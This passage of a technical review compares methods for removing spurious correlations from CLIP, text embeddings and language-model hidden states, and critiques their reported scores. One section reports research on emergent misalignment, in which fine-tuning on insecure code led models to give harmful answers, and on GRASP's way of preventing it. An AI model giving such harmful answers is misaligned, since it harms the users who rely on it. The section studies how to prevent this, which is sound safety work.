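$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} \langle \Pi x, v^j \rangle - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{R} \langle \Pi x, u^k \rangle .$$

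As before, the $v^j$ are the spurious directions and the $u^k$ are the useful ones, both derived from a language model's answers. The aim is to reduce the components of $\Pi x$ along the spurious directions and increase those along the useful ones.

As written, the loss has no minimum. Let $\bar{v}$ and $\bar{u}$ be the averages of the two sets of directions and $\bar{x}$ the average image embedding. The average loss is then $(\bar{v} - \bar{u})^\top \Pi \bar{x}$, which is linear in $\Pi$ and can fall forever. Its gradient never changes, so ordinary gradient descent keeps moving $\Pi$ in the same direction. If $\tau$ is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, the edited embedding is

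$$\Pi x = \Pi_0 x + \tau\, (\bar{x}^\top x)\, (\bar{u} - \bar{v}) .$$

Training therefore adds a multiple of one fixed vector to every image embedding. CLIP's image embeddings occupy a narrow region of the space, so $\bar{x}^\top x$ should be positive and fairly similar across images. The added term then has much the same effect as adding a constant to one class's score, or moving the decision threshold.

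The sign of a direction matters here too, unlike in RoboShot. If the direction is "water background" minus "land background", this loss pushes images towards land, and reversing the direction reverses the push. Taking the absolute value or the square of each spurious component would remove this dependence on sign.

How far the matrix moves depends on when training stops. Adila and colleagues tried learning rates between $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ on Waterbirds, with batches of 16 to 64 images and at most 300 epochs (passes through the training images). Over 300 epochs, $\tau$ can range from about 0.0003 to 0.02, depending on the learning rate and batch size. They selected the final model by its performance on labelled validation images, so those labels help determine the stopping point, which the loss can't do. If they selected it by worst-group accuracy, the validation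 images needed group labels as well.

The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) for CLIP ViT-B/32, with the standard deviation over five random seeds for LFA.

| Dataset | RoboShot | LFA, full validation set | LFA, 100 validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 54.5 | 55.2 ± 0.8 | 53.6 ± 1.8 |
| CelebA | 80.5 | 83.4 ± 1.0 | 83.8 ± 1.2 |
| PACS | 79.7 | 84.3 ± 1.3 | 82.5 ± 2.2 |
| VLCS | 25.0 | 36.5 ± 5.0 | 37.4 ± 3.3 |

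Average accuracy also rose on all four datasets, by 1.0 to 2.9 points. Worst-group accuracy clearly rose on CelebA but hardly rose on Waterbirds. The largest gains were on PACS and VLCS, but their test sets here were only a fifth of the images, so the worst groups must have been very small.

The variation between seeds is puzzling because, with a linear loss, the order of the training images makes almost no difference to the matrix at the end of an epoch, and the starting matrix is always the same. On Waterbirds and CelebA, where the data splits were fixed, runs that used the same settings and the full validation set should have given nearly identical results. The code may therefore contain a step that the formula omits, such as rescaling $\Pi x$. A useful control would use the same 100 labelled images to choose a constant to add to each class's score after RoboShot's ordinary edit.

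#### PRISM: training on descriptions alone

*PRISM* (Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues, 2025) also learns a projection, but from texts instead of images. Much as in RoboShot, a language model receives the class names and lists attributes that tend to accompany those classes. It then writes a scene description for each combination of class and attribute, such as a camel in a desert and a camel somewhere else. No person has to name the attributes or label any data.

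Let $e_{a,y}$ be the embedding of the description for class $y$ and attribute $a$, after multiplication by the projection $P$. (The printed loss leaves out $P$, although training adjusts nothing else.) Up to a constant factor, the loss is

$$\sum_{y}\sum_{a \neq a'} \big(1 - \langle e_{a,y}, e_{a',y} \rangle\big) + \sum_{a}\sum_{y \neq y'} \max\big(0,\; \langle e_{a,y}, e_{a,y'} \rangle - m\big) .$$

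The left-hand sum draws together descriptions of the same class in different settings. On its own, it would allow every description to have the same embedding. The right-hand sum prevents this by penalising descriptions of different classes in the same setting when their similarity exceeds a margin $m$. If the projected embeddings have length one, neither sum can fall below zero, so this loss doesn't have LFA's problem.

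PRISM applies $P$ to both the image and the class texts before comparing them. The main risk is that $P$ is learned from text descriptions but also applied to images. For 512-dimensional embeddings, $P$ can have 262,144 entries, and a few descriptions leave most of them undetermined. The projection may therefore separate the descriptions perfectly and still affect images in unintended ways. Molahasani and colleagues rely on the hypothesis that texts and images contain similar biases. On both Waterbirds and CelebA, they report higher worst-group accuracy than other methods that use no image data, with no loss of overall accuracy.

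They also propose PRISM-mini, which skips the training. It uses the projection $P_0$ that Chuang and colleagues had applied to class texts, but a language model chooses the attributes instead of a person. Projecting the images as well doesn't change their inner products with the projected class texts, since $P_0^\top P_0 = P_0$ and so $(P_0x)^\top (P_0c) = x^\top P_0 c$. PRISM-mini is therefore close to RoboShot without amplification.

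### Editing or choosing the class texts

Chuang and colleagues found that this projection alone gave mixed results, so they added a correction called calibration. It uses pairs of texts that name the same class with different values of the attribute, such as a waterbird on water and a waterbird on land. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the two embeddings in pair $i$, and $P_0$ the original projection. Calibration looks for a matrix that stays close to $P_0$ but shrinks these differences:

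$$\min_P \; \lVert P - P_0 \rVert^2 + \frac{\kappa}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert P d_i \rVert^2 , \qquad P^* = P_0 \Big( I + \frac{\kappa}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i d_i^\top \Big)^{-1} .$$

With a single pair whose difference has length $\ell$, the bracket divides the component along that difference by $1 + \kappa \ell^2$, so a large $\kappa$ nearly removes it. These differences closely resemble RoboShot's concept directions, and the left-hand sum in PRISM's loss has the same purpose. Calibration needs no images or labels, but a person has to write the texts.

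In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, calibration raised worst-group accuracy for ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds from 31.9% to 58.6%, 13.4 points above RoboShot. On CelebA it reached 77.7%, 4.9 points below RoboShot.

#### Averaging texts that name the background

"Ideal words", an even simpler edit by Trager and colleagues, did better on Waterbirds. It combines the class text with texts for each value of the spurious attribute and averages the results into one embedding per class. With this method, ViT-L/14 reached a worst-group accuracy of 64.2%. Group prompting, which also names both backgrounds but classifies by the single best-matching text, scored 10.4% with the same model. Naming the background can therefore help a great deal, if a match between one text and the image's background can't determine the class. On CelebA, ideal words scored 76.7%, compared with 68.9% for group prompting and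 82.6% for RoboShot.

#### SAGE: choosing a prompt without naming a concept

All these methods need a person or a language model to name the spurious concept. *SAGE* (2025) avoids this by choosing prompts that give larger differences between the classes' similarities, on the grounds that such prompts tend to capture what defines a class. It needs no training, language model or list of attributes.

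Preferring the larger difference makes sense if prompts vary mainly in how clearly they express the class, but a large difference can also come from the background. In the invented example of a landbird over water, the background contributed −0.56 to the margin and the bird 0.36, so the classifier chose "waterbird" by 0.20. A prompt that put twice as much background into the class texts would raise this difference to 0.76. A prompt without any background would give the right answer with a difference of 0.36, so choosing the larger difference would select the worse prompt. How often this happens depends on the prompts available, so the support for the rule is more experimental than theoretical.

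#### Training the prompt

Jiang and colleagues use class labels to train a few vectors that replace the words around the class name in the text prompt, leaving CLIP unchanged. When the data are skewed, ordinary training of these vectors harms worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, it reduced ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy from 82.9% to 23.9%, while raising average accuracy from 85.8% to 94.4%.

Debiased prompt tuning (DPT) uses CLIP to predict each training image's spurious attribute and forms groups from the predictions. It then gives more weight to images from groups that are small or hard to classify. Worst-group accuracy reached 88.4% on CelebA and 86.5% on Waterbirds. "Without annotations" in the paper's title refers only to the spurious attribute, because training uses every image's class label. These scores give an idea of how much class labels help.

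### Erasing a concept while protecting the task

With labels for the spurious concept, one can guarantee that no linear classifier will find it. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), by Belrose and colleagues, does this with the smallest possible average squared change to the embeddings. For a concept with two values, it uses the covariance $\Sigma_{x,z}$ between embeddings and concept labels, the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the embeddings and their mean $\mu$:

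$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{\Sigma_{x,z}^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}{\Sigma_{x,z}^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Sigma_{x,z}}\; \Sigma_{x,z} .$$

Afterwards, the embeddings have zero covariance with the concept, and no linear classifier can use them to predict the concept better than a constant guess. The guarantee holds for the data used to compute the covariances.

A zero-shot margin between two classes is also a linear function of the embedding, so LEACE leaves it uncorrelated with the background. On skewed data, this removes too much correlation. If 95% of birds appear against the matching background, even a perfect bird classifier's answers correlate with the background.

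A small example shows what this costs. Let each embedding have two coordinates, the bird $y$ and the background $b$, each 1 or −1 and equally common. They match in 95% of images, so their correlation is 0.9 and $\Sigma_{x,z} = (0.9, 1)$. LEACE then turns $(y, b)$ into

$$(y - 0.9\,b,\; 0) .$$

The bird coordinate shrinks to 0.1 in the 95% of images with the matching background and grows to 1.9 in the others. It still has the right sign, but a little noise could now reverse the sign in the images where the coordinate shrank. The covariance between the bird coordinate and the class falls from 1 to 0.19.

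SPLICE, the method by Holstege and colleagues described earlier, adds the condition that the covariance with the task must stay the same. In this example, only one projection satisfies both conditions:

$$(y, b) \;\mapsto\; \frac{y - 0.9\,b}{0.19}\; (1,\; 0.9) .$$

The bird coordinate's covariance with the class is 1 again, but its value is now 10 in rare images, compared with about 0.53 in typical ones. The ratio between these values hasn't changed, because both methods keep only the combination $y - 0.9\,b$. SPLICE has more freedom to preserve task information in a space with many dimensions.

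The problem goes away if each class appears equally often against both backgrounds, because then $\Sigma_{x,z} = (0, 1)$ and LEACE deletes the background coordinate. But balancing the sample this way requires both class and background labels. RoboShot's directions come from texts, so they don't depend on how often class and background occur together in any set of images, though they may contain correlations that CLIP learned in training.

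### Comparing the reported scores

The published scores come from experiments that differ in important ways. For unedited ViT-L/14, Adila and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 27.3%, Lu and colleagues report 31.9%, Jiang and colleagues report 43.2%, and Chuang and colleagues report 45.3%. This 18-point range is as large as RoboShot's gain with that model.

Some comparisons also mix scores from different experiments. Jiang and colleagues give the same scores for Chuang and colleagues' projection as the original paper, including the suspicious CelebA result that duplicates one for Waterbirds, but compare them with a new unedited baseline. Calibration therefore looks harmful on CelebA with ViT-L/14, at 76.1% against 82.9% for the unedited model, which scored 72.8% in the original experiments. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* lists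 a worst-group accuracy of 69.6% and an average of 96.1% for RoboShot with ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. The gap it lists, 42.45 points, fits only the scores of 26.6% and 69.1% from the TIE experiments, so the higher figures are probably a copying error.

For RoboShot and group prompting with both ViT models, Lu and colleagues report the same worst-group scores as Adila and colleagues on both datasets and the same averages on CelebA, but their Waterbirds averages are 10 to 16 points lower. Most likely, the predictions were the same, but Adila and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training data, as Sagawa and colleagues do, while Lu and colleagues used plain averages. If so, the number of errors on Waterbirds can't be calculated from the RoboShot paper's averages and the size of the test set, and the error counts given earlier are wrong. RoboShot's plain averages, 71.9% and 64.4%,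 are both below the 77.8% that a classifier would get by always answering "landbird".

Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy (%). Scores are comparable only within one set of experiments, and even there the RoboShot rows may use different class texts. DAT is grouped with TIE because it reuses TIE's baselines.

| Experiments | Method | Labels used | ViT-B/32, Waterbirds | ViT-B/32, CelebA | ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | ViT-L/14, CelebA |
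|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboShot | Unedited | None | 27.9 / 80.7 | 72.7 / 80.1 | 27.3 / 88.7 | 74.3 / 80.6 |
| RoboShot | RoboShot | None | 54.4 / 82.0 | 80.5 / 84.8 | 45.2 / 79.9 | 82.6 / 85.5 |
| RoboShot | LFA | Validation images | 55.2 / 83.8 | 83.4 / 86.7 | – | – |
| TIE and DAT | Unedited | None | 41.4 / 68.5 | 78.9 / 84.3 | 31.9 / 83.7 | 73.4 / 81.2 |
| TIE and DAT | RoboShot | None | 54.4 / 71.9 | 80.5 / 84.8 | 45.2 / 64.4 | 82.6 / 85.5 |
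| TIE and DAT | Ideal words | None, attribute named | 60.3 / 79.2 | 78.1 / 81.0 | 64.2 / 87.7 | 76.7 / 89.2 |
| TIE and DAT | Calibration | None, attribute named | 55.0 / 69.2 | 77.9 / 82.3 | 58.6 / 86.3 | 77.7 / 81.4 |
| TIE and DAT | TIE\* | None, attribute named | 61.2 / 76.9 | 82.6 / 85.1 | 61.6 / 79.0 | 82.0 / 84.3 |
| TIE and DAT | TIE | Attribute of every image | 71.4 / 79.8 | 82.6 / 85.1 | 78.8 / 84.1 | 84.6 / 86.2 |
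| TIE and DAT | DAT\* | Class of reference images | 64.0 / 82.3 | 78.5 / 87.1 | 79.8 / 87.9 | 84.9 / 86.5 |
| TIE and DAT | DAT | Class and attribute of reference images | 75.1 / 80.4 | 78.5 / 87.1 | 83.3 / 89.6 | 84.9 / 86.5 |
| DPT | Unedited | None | – | – | 43.2 / 84.0 | 82.9 / 85.8 |
| DPT | Calibration | None, attribute named | – | – | 68.8 / 84.5 | 76.1 / 87.0 |
| DPT | DPT | Class of training images | – | – | 86.5 / 90.2 | 88.4 / 89.7 |

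On Waterbirds, every other edit in the TIE and DAT experiments beat RoboShot in the worst group, but each relied on a person who already knew that the background mattered. On CelebA, RoboShot did better than ideal words and calibration with both models, even though it had to find the attribute itself. No experiment in the table uses the language model's answers with TIE\* or calibration, so the table doesn't show how much of RoboShot's deficit on Waterbirds comes from its list of concepts and how much from its edit.

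## Text classifiers and the hidden states of language models

RoboShot's edit also applies to text embeddings. One encoder embeds the input, the class names and the concept descriptions, so there is no gap between image and text embeddings. Adila and colleagues tested the edit on four text datasets, using removal without amplification.

In CivilComments and HateXplain, the task is to detect toxic or offensive comments, and the spurious attribute is a mention of a demographic group. In Amazon, the task is to classify reviews as positive or negative, and the groups are product categories. In Gender Bias, the task is to decide whether a text is about a woman or a man, and the two classes are also the groups.

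The embeddings came from BERT and from Ada, an OpenAI model. As a baseline, Adila and colleagues asked another model for the class of each text. This direct prompting used BART-MNLI, a model trained for natural language inference, in the BERT rows below and ChatGPT in the Ada rows. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy (%).

| Dataset | Source of the spurious concepts | Embedding | Unedited | RoboShot | Direct prompting |
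|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Dataset annotations | BERT | 33.3 / 48.1 | 42.3 / 49.7 | 15.7 / 32.5 |
| CivilComments | Dataset annotations | Ada | 43.2 / 56.2 | 44.9 / 56.6 | 19.2 / 85.6 |
| HateXplain | Dataset annotations | BERT | 0.0 / 60.4 | 14.0 / 57.3 | 5.3 / 61.2 |
| HateXplain | Dataset annotations | Ada | 14.3 / 62.8 | 21.1 / 63.6 | 12.2 / 55.4 |
| Amazon | ChatGPT | BERT | 64.2 / 81.1 | 64.4 / 81.0 | 36.0 / 74.9 |
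| Amazon | ChatGPT | Ada | 63.4 / 81.2 | 63.8 / 82.9 | 73.5 / 80.1 |
| Gender Bias | ChatGPT | BERT | 83.7 / 84.8 | 84.9 / 85.1 | 78.4 / 86.1 |
| Gender Bias | ChatGPT | Ada | 60.0 / 77.9 | 60.1 / 78.0 | 86.6 / 90.1 |

Worst-group accuracy rose in all eight cases, but nearly all of the improvement came from the two toxicity datasets, whose own annotations supplied the concepts. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on those datasets, compared with an average of 0.5 points and a maximum of 1.2 where ChatGPT supplied the concepts. The text experiments therefore give almost no support to the part of RoboShot that discovers concepts. A language model might still have found useful concepts for the toxicity datasets, since UNMASK later got most of the CivilComments identities from GPT-4o.

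The questions put to ChatGPT may explain the small gains. Differences between good and bad reviews have little to do with Amazon's product categories. In Gender Bias, gender is the class to be predicted, so even a stereotyped difference between comments about women and comments about men can be evidence for it.

The largest gain, 14 points for BERT on HateXplain, may come from a single comment. The paper lists six comments in the worst group, but a group must have at least 43 comments to score 14.0%. The scores before and after the edit therefore probably describe different groups. If the group that started at 0% had six comments, one correct answer would have raised its score to 16.7%, above the 14.0% reported after the edit.

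Direct prompting with ChatGPT beat RoboShot with Ada by 9.7 points on Amazon and 26.5 on Gender Bias, but was 25.7 points worse on CivilComments and 8.9 worse on HateXplain. ChatGPT may have answered "toxic" too rarely on CivilComments, which would produce a high average if most comments are harmless. RoboShot only narrowed BERT's gap to ChatGPT on Gender Bias from 2.9 points to 1.7 and left BERT 9.1 points behind on Amazon, although Adila and colleagues claim that it lifts older models to ChatGPT's level on both datasets. RoboShot's remaining advantage is that it queries the language model once per task, while direct prompting queries it for each of 90,078 Amazon reviews.

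Adila and colleagues also tried calibration, which corrects for class names that score highly regardless of the text. RoboShot had higher worst-group accuracy than calibration in five of eight cases. But on Gender Bias with Ada, calibration raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 77.8%, while RoboShot's removal left it at 60.1%. Most of that model's error seems to have come from a general preference for one class.

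### CURE: training a network to remove concepts

*CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to remove concepts from text embeddings. GPT-4o first labels every document with a concept, such as "food" for a restaurant review. A classifier learns to predict the concepts from the embeddings, and a second network learns to change the embeddings until the classifier's predictions are close to uniform. Mapping every text to the same vector would also achieve that, so a third network has to reconstruct the original embedding from the changed one. Without this third network, accuracy with RoBERTa on Yelp reviews fell from 91.5% to 79.8%.

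The final stage trains a sentiment classifier together with a small network that controls how much of the concept remains. A user can also strengthen a concept, which may help if the concept is real evidence of sentiment. Humorous film reviews, for example, are mostly positive.

Kocak and colleagues tested the classifiers on reviews whose concepts had little correlation with sentiment. CURE raised accuracy by 1.8 to 4.7 points over ordinary fine-tuning across three models and two datasets. The 10-point gain in F1 score that they highlight is for one model on one dataset. CURE trains on class labels and on GPT-4o's concept labels, although they call it unsupervised. It needs no human to label concepts, but it uses far more information than RoboShot.

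### From one embedding to many hidden states

A generative language model has no single embedding to edit. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector for each token at every layer. These vectors are its hidden states. To choose the most likely next token, the model compares the last token's final state $h$ with a vector $u_j$ for each token in its vocabulary:

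$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_j \; h^\top u_j .$$

This is the zero-shot rule with the vocabulary in place of the classes, so an edit to $h$ has the same simple effect on the scores as in CLIP. An edit at an earlier layer passes through the nonlinear layers after it, so no inner product gives its effect on the output. The edit must also be repeated for every token the model generates.

Finding a concept's direction is also harder in a language model's hidden states than in CLIP. CLIP's training places the text "water background" near images that show water, so a text description can represent the concept. Language models have no similar training to bring the hidden state after reading "prefers the first option" close to the state when the model is about to choose the first option. Methods for hidden states therefore build their directions from examples of the behaviour.

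### SteerFair: finding a preference for answer positions

Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Bias in Latent Space*, apply this idea to models that favour answers in a certain position. Their method, SteerFair, uses questions without their correct answers:

1. List the rules a biased model might follow. A question with $m$ options gives $m$ rules, from "always choose the first option" to "always choose the last".
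2. Write examples that follow each rule. Every question appears with its options in different orders, followed by whichever answer is in the chosen position. Rotating the options gives $m$ orders instead of all $m!$.
3. Run the model on these examples and record the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, at the last token. For each head and rule, take the first principal component, the direction in which the outputs vary most.
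4. Make the $m$ directions for each head orthogonal with QR decomposition and average them into one vector $\tilde{v}$.
5. When the model answers a new question, subtract $\alpha \tilde{v}$ from the outputs of $K$ selected heads, then rescale the result to its previous length.

The last step is a fixed shift, like TIE's, so the sign of $\tilde{v}$ matters. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and the formulas don't determine whether subtracting it moves the model away from the rule or towards it. Principal component analysis also normally subtracts the mean first, which would discard what all the examples of a rule have in common and keep what varies among them, such as whether the answer is "yes" or "no". The case for SteerFair therefore depends mainly on its results.

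The table gives average accuracy (%) across option orders, with the standard deviation in percentage points in brackets. ScienceQA has multiple-choice science questions, and the task in VGR is to judge whether a caption fits an image. Inference-time intervention (ITI) also steers attention heads but learns its directions from labelled examples.

| Dataset | Model | Unedited | ITI, 100 labels | ITI, 500 labels | SteerFair |
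|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | LLaVA | 64.3 (2.4) | 64.2 (2.9) | 64.1 (1.5) | 65.5 (1.7) |
| ScienceQA | IDEFICS | 59.0 (18.1) | 54.7 (7.9) | 56.0 (12.5) | 58.7 (15.2) |
| ScienceQA | InstructBLIP | 56.3 (21.3) | 55.4 (25.7) | 55.4 (25.9) | 56.9 (9.2) |
| VGR | LLaVA | 71.0 (12.6) | 65.9 (7.9) | 71.6 (9.1) | 71.5 (5.4) |
| VGR | IDEFICS | 52.6 (15.1) | 52.2 (28.6) | 50.5 (5.1) | 52.1 (6.0) |
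| VGR | InstructBLIP | 51.4 (24.2) | 50.3 (30.3) | 50.3 (17.2) | 50.3 (0.6) |

SteerFair reduced the spread in all six cases, from about 16 points to 6 on average, and left average accuracy almost unchanged. The abstract describes an advantage of "10.86% accuracy points" over ITI with 100 labels, but that figure matches the average difference in spread. The average advantage in accuracy was about 2 points. ITI with 100 labels is also a weak baseline, since its average spread was slightly larger than that of the unedited models.

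A model can have a small spread and still answer poorly. InstructBLIP's spread on VGR fell from 24.2 points to 0.6, but its accuracy was 50.3% on a task where guessing gives 50%. A model that always answered "yes" would have no spread and be about as accurate.

These results also depend on tuning $\alpha$ and $K$, and measuring accuracy or its spread to tune them requires labelled questions. Without tuning, SteerFair still reduced the spread but sometimes lowered average accuracy. On VGR, LLaVA's spread fell to 2.3 points while its average accuracy fell from 71.0% to 67.0%.

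The benefit was smaller for questions with more options, which Adila and colleagues attribute to the averaging step. The arithmetic supports this explanation, because an average of $m$ orthonormal directions has a component of only $1/m$ along each one. That component is 0.5 with two options and 0.2 with five, so the same $\alpha$ pushes less against each rule with five.

Directions from one yes/no dataset sometimes worked on another. With directions from MME, a benchmark of questions about images, LLaVA's spread on VGR fell to 1.5 points. But with directions from VGR, InstructBLIP's score on MME dropped from 1,176 to 844 and its spread more than tripled. The directions therefore generalise less reliably than the paper claims.

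SteerFair needs someone to name the bias and list its rules, which is easy for answer positions but not for misinformation or harmful text. *FairSteer* (2025) steers hidden states to reduce social bias. On BBQ, a test of stereotypes in question answering, it raised accuracy and lowered bias scores for all six models tested. On UnQover, a similar test, the competing method CAL did better for some models when the prompt contained no examples.

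### AlignEZ: directions from a model's own answers

A model can also write the examples itself. In *Alignment, Simplified*, Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024) use such examples to make pretrained models give more helpful and less harmful answers. The unwanted concept here is a trait such as vagueness, and it need not be correlated with a class.

For each query, their method, AlignEZ, has the model describe a helpful agent and a harmful one, then answer the query as each of them. It discards pairs of answers with very similar embeddings. For every remaining pair, it subtracts the hidden state at the end of the harmful answer from the state at the end of the helpful one, separately at each layer. A singular value decomposition of these differences gives a set of orthogonal directions $\theta$. AlignEZ applies the edit at the five layers where the directions account for most of the query's hidden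 state:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\, \sigma(x^\top \theta)\, \theta .$$

To remove harmful content, $\alpha$ is −1 and $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero. This is RoboShot's removal step applied only to positive components. To add helpful content, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\sigma$ is the hyperbolic tangent, which limits each addition to length one.

AlignEZ also selects directions for each query. It removes those with a positive cosine similarity to the query's state and amplifies the rest. But the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, and replacing $\theta$ by $-\theta$ moves a direction from one set to the other, so the selection depends partly on which sign the computation happens to return.

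The stated purpose of the selection is to add helpful content that the query lacks, but the formula strengthens what is already there. For example, a component of −0.5 along $\theta$ becomes −0.96, which is further from $\theta$. The accompanying theory doesn't cover this problem. It reuses RoboShot's noise model and average weights, covers only the last layer and leaves out $\sigma$.

Adila and colleagues tested AlignEZ on four pretrained models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and four kinds of task, including writing and resistance to harmful requests. GPT-4 compared each edited model's answers with the original model's. The net win rate, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, was positive in 14 of 16 cases and averaged 7.2 points. The rate was positive in 12 cases for ITI and in nine for CAA, another steering method, although both used human preference data.

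The comparison somewhat favours AlignEZ because its prompts suited the task, with a "creative agent" and a "dull and boring agent" for writing, while the preference data for ITI and CAA came from general conversations. The SteerFair paper also cites evidence that GPT-4 favours the first answer when it acts as a judge. This could distort the win rates unless GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders.

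AlignEZ may be more useful as a supplement to training. When applied to a model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 1% of the human preference data, it matched a DPO model trained on 25%.

### Preventing new correlations during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also introduce spurious correlations. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to write insecure code made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The effect didn't appear when the training data framed the same code as educational. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, interpret this as a correlation in the training data between the task and a malicious persona.

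Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), by Casademunt and colleagues, deletes the directions for unwanted concepts from a model's hidden states during training, so the model can't reduce its loss by relying on them. One version takes the directions from principal components and the other from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into learned features. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues class both versions as labelled methods and object that deletion can also remove information needed for the task.

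Their own method, GRASP, has three stages. It fine-tunes the model normally, using LoRA, which adds a small trainable change $\Delta W$ to each selected weight matrix. It then computes the leading singular vectors of each change, $u$ on the output side and $v$ on the input side. Finally, it discards the changes and trains again from the start, removing one component from every gradient $g$:

$$g \leftarrow g - (u^\top g\, v)\, u v^\top .$$

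This stops training from changing the strength of the link from input direction $v$ to output direction $u$, so the link stays as it was in the pretrained model. GRASP therefore can't correct a correlation learned in pretraining, such as CLIP's association between waterbirds and water.

#### When the leading singular vectors are the spurious ones

The theorem behind GRASP treats $\Delta W$ as proportional to the sum of the gradients from $N$ training examples. It splits each gradient into a spurious part $g_i^S$ and a task part $g_i^T$ and makes three assumptions:

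- **The spurious part is consistent.** Every example pushes along the same link, $g_i^S = \alpha_i\, u_S v_S^\top$, with a positive strength $\alpha_i$ that averages $\bar{\alpha}_S$.
- **The task is complex.** The average task gradient $\mu_T$ is spread about evenly over $r_T$ singular directions. Individual examples differ from it by independent noise with mean zero and an average squared size of at most $\tau^2$.
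- **The spurious part dominates.** $\bar{\alpha}_S$ is much larger than both $\lVert \mu_T \rVert_F$, the overall size of the average task gradient, and $\tau / \sqrt{N}$.

If $u_1$ and $v_1$ are the leading singular vectors of $\Delta W$, then

$$|u_1^\top u_S| \, |v_1^\top v_S| \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1}{\bar{\alpha}_S} \left( \frac{2 \lVert \mu_T \rVert_F}{\sqrt{r_T}} + O\big( \tau / \sqrt{N} \big) \right) .$$

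A product of 1 means perfect identification. The proof shows that the largest singular value of $\Delta W$ is at least the strength of $\Delta W$ along the true spurious link. It is at most the sum of a term set by the overlap between $u_1 v_1^\top$ and that link and the contributions of the task and the noise.

If the average task gradient is a fifth as large as the spurious one and covers 25 directions, the product is at least 0.92 with many examples. If the two gradients are equally large and the task covers only four directions, the lower bound is zero, so it guarantees nothing.

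The argument depends mostly on the last assumption. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that a spurious link is unfamiliar to the pretrained model and therefore produces large gradients, but a task can be just as unfamiliar. They describe the bound's failure in such cases as a strength, because the method then doesn't identify a factor that isn't dominant. However, the algorithm still returns a leading singular vector and blocks it, whether it represents a persona or the task. They recommend inspecting the vectors to judge whether each represents something worth removing, so a person still has to decide what is spurious.

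#### Results on three datasets

The main experiment fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter coding model on insecure code. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, excluding incoherent answers, and the percentage of vulnerable code on held-out tasks, which the training was meant to increase.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 93.9 |
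| CAFT, principal components | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| Gradient removal, labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6 | 78.8 |
| Gradient removal, labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0 | 92.3 |

GRASP removed the misalignment and kept nearly all of the task performance, which is good evidence that the blocked directions didn't mainly represent the task. The misalignment returned in the second epoch when the same gradient edit used a labelled direction, so that method worked less well. Zero misaligned answers out of 800 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%.

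The gains were less clear for a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. With ordinary fine-tuning, 2.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.5% with GRASP, a difference of fewer than 20 answers. With a CAFT-style edit that used GRASP's directions, 1.3% were misaligned, but the model followed the intended style of medical advice more closely, scoring 2.85 out of 5 compared with 2.28 with GRASP.

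The third dataset contained financial advice from Reddit, with 70% of the documents leaning right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's score for right-leaning answers on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, while fine-tuning with GRASP raised it only to 0.397. The paper reports that GRASP also improved the financial content, which scored 0.99 out of 5, compared with 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning. But the model had scored 1.69 before fine-tuning, so both versions gave worse financial advice than the original.

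Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets where they expected the assumptions to hold. The largest singular value averaged 2.3 times the next one on the medical data and 2.8 times on the financial data. This is consistent with a single dominant factor but doesn't show that the factor is spurious. The educational version of the insecure code would be a useful control. If training on it produces an equally dominant direction in the weight changes but no misalignment, dominance alone can't distinguish a spurious factor from a harmless one.

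## Finding spurious concepts from the model's own activations

A language model's list of common associations can miss what a particular classifier relies on. The alternative is to split the classifier's activations (the numbers it computes for each input) into separate concepts, then decide which are spurious. The split usually needs no labels, but identifying the spurious concepts still requires information about the task. Most of the methods below get this information from class labels, and some also use labels for the spurious attribute.

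### Learning from the classifier's mistakes

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) look for spurious concepts in the images a classifier gets wrong. They assume that the classifier misses a waterbird mainly because the usual water is absent, and mistakes a landbird for a waterbird mainly because water is present. A class's spurious concept should therefore be absent from the misses (images of that class that the classifier labels as another class) and present in the false alarms (images of other classes that it labels as that class).

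The classifiers here are ordinary image networks trained on skewed data, not zero-shot models. The method doesn't retrain them. It needs a held-out set of images with class labels but no group labels, and it repeats these steps for each class:

1. Take all the images that the classifier assigns to the class, rightly or wrongly, and cut them into patches.
2. Run the patches through the network up to its last hidden layer, where every activation is zero or positive. Stack the results in a matrix $A$ and approximate it as $A \approx UW^\top$, where $U$ and $W$ contain no negative numbers. This is non-negative matrix factorisation. Each column of $W$ is a concept, and $U$ records how much of each concept a patch contains.
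3. For each miss and false alarm, with activations $a$ and true class $y$, take one gradient step that reduces the classifier's loss $L$. The step changes the activations, not the network: $a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L(a, y)$. Set any negative values in $a'$ to zero.
4. Express $a$ and $a'$ as non-negative combinations of the concepts. A concept is active if its coefficient is above zero.
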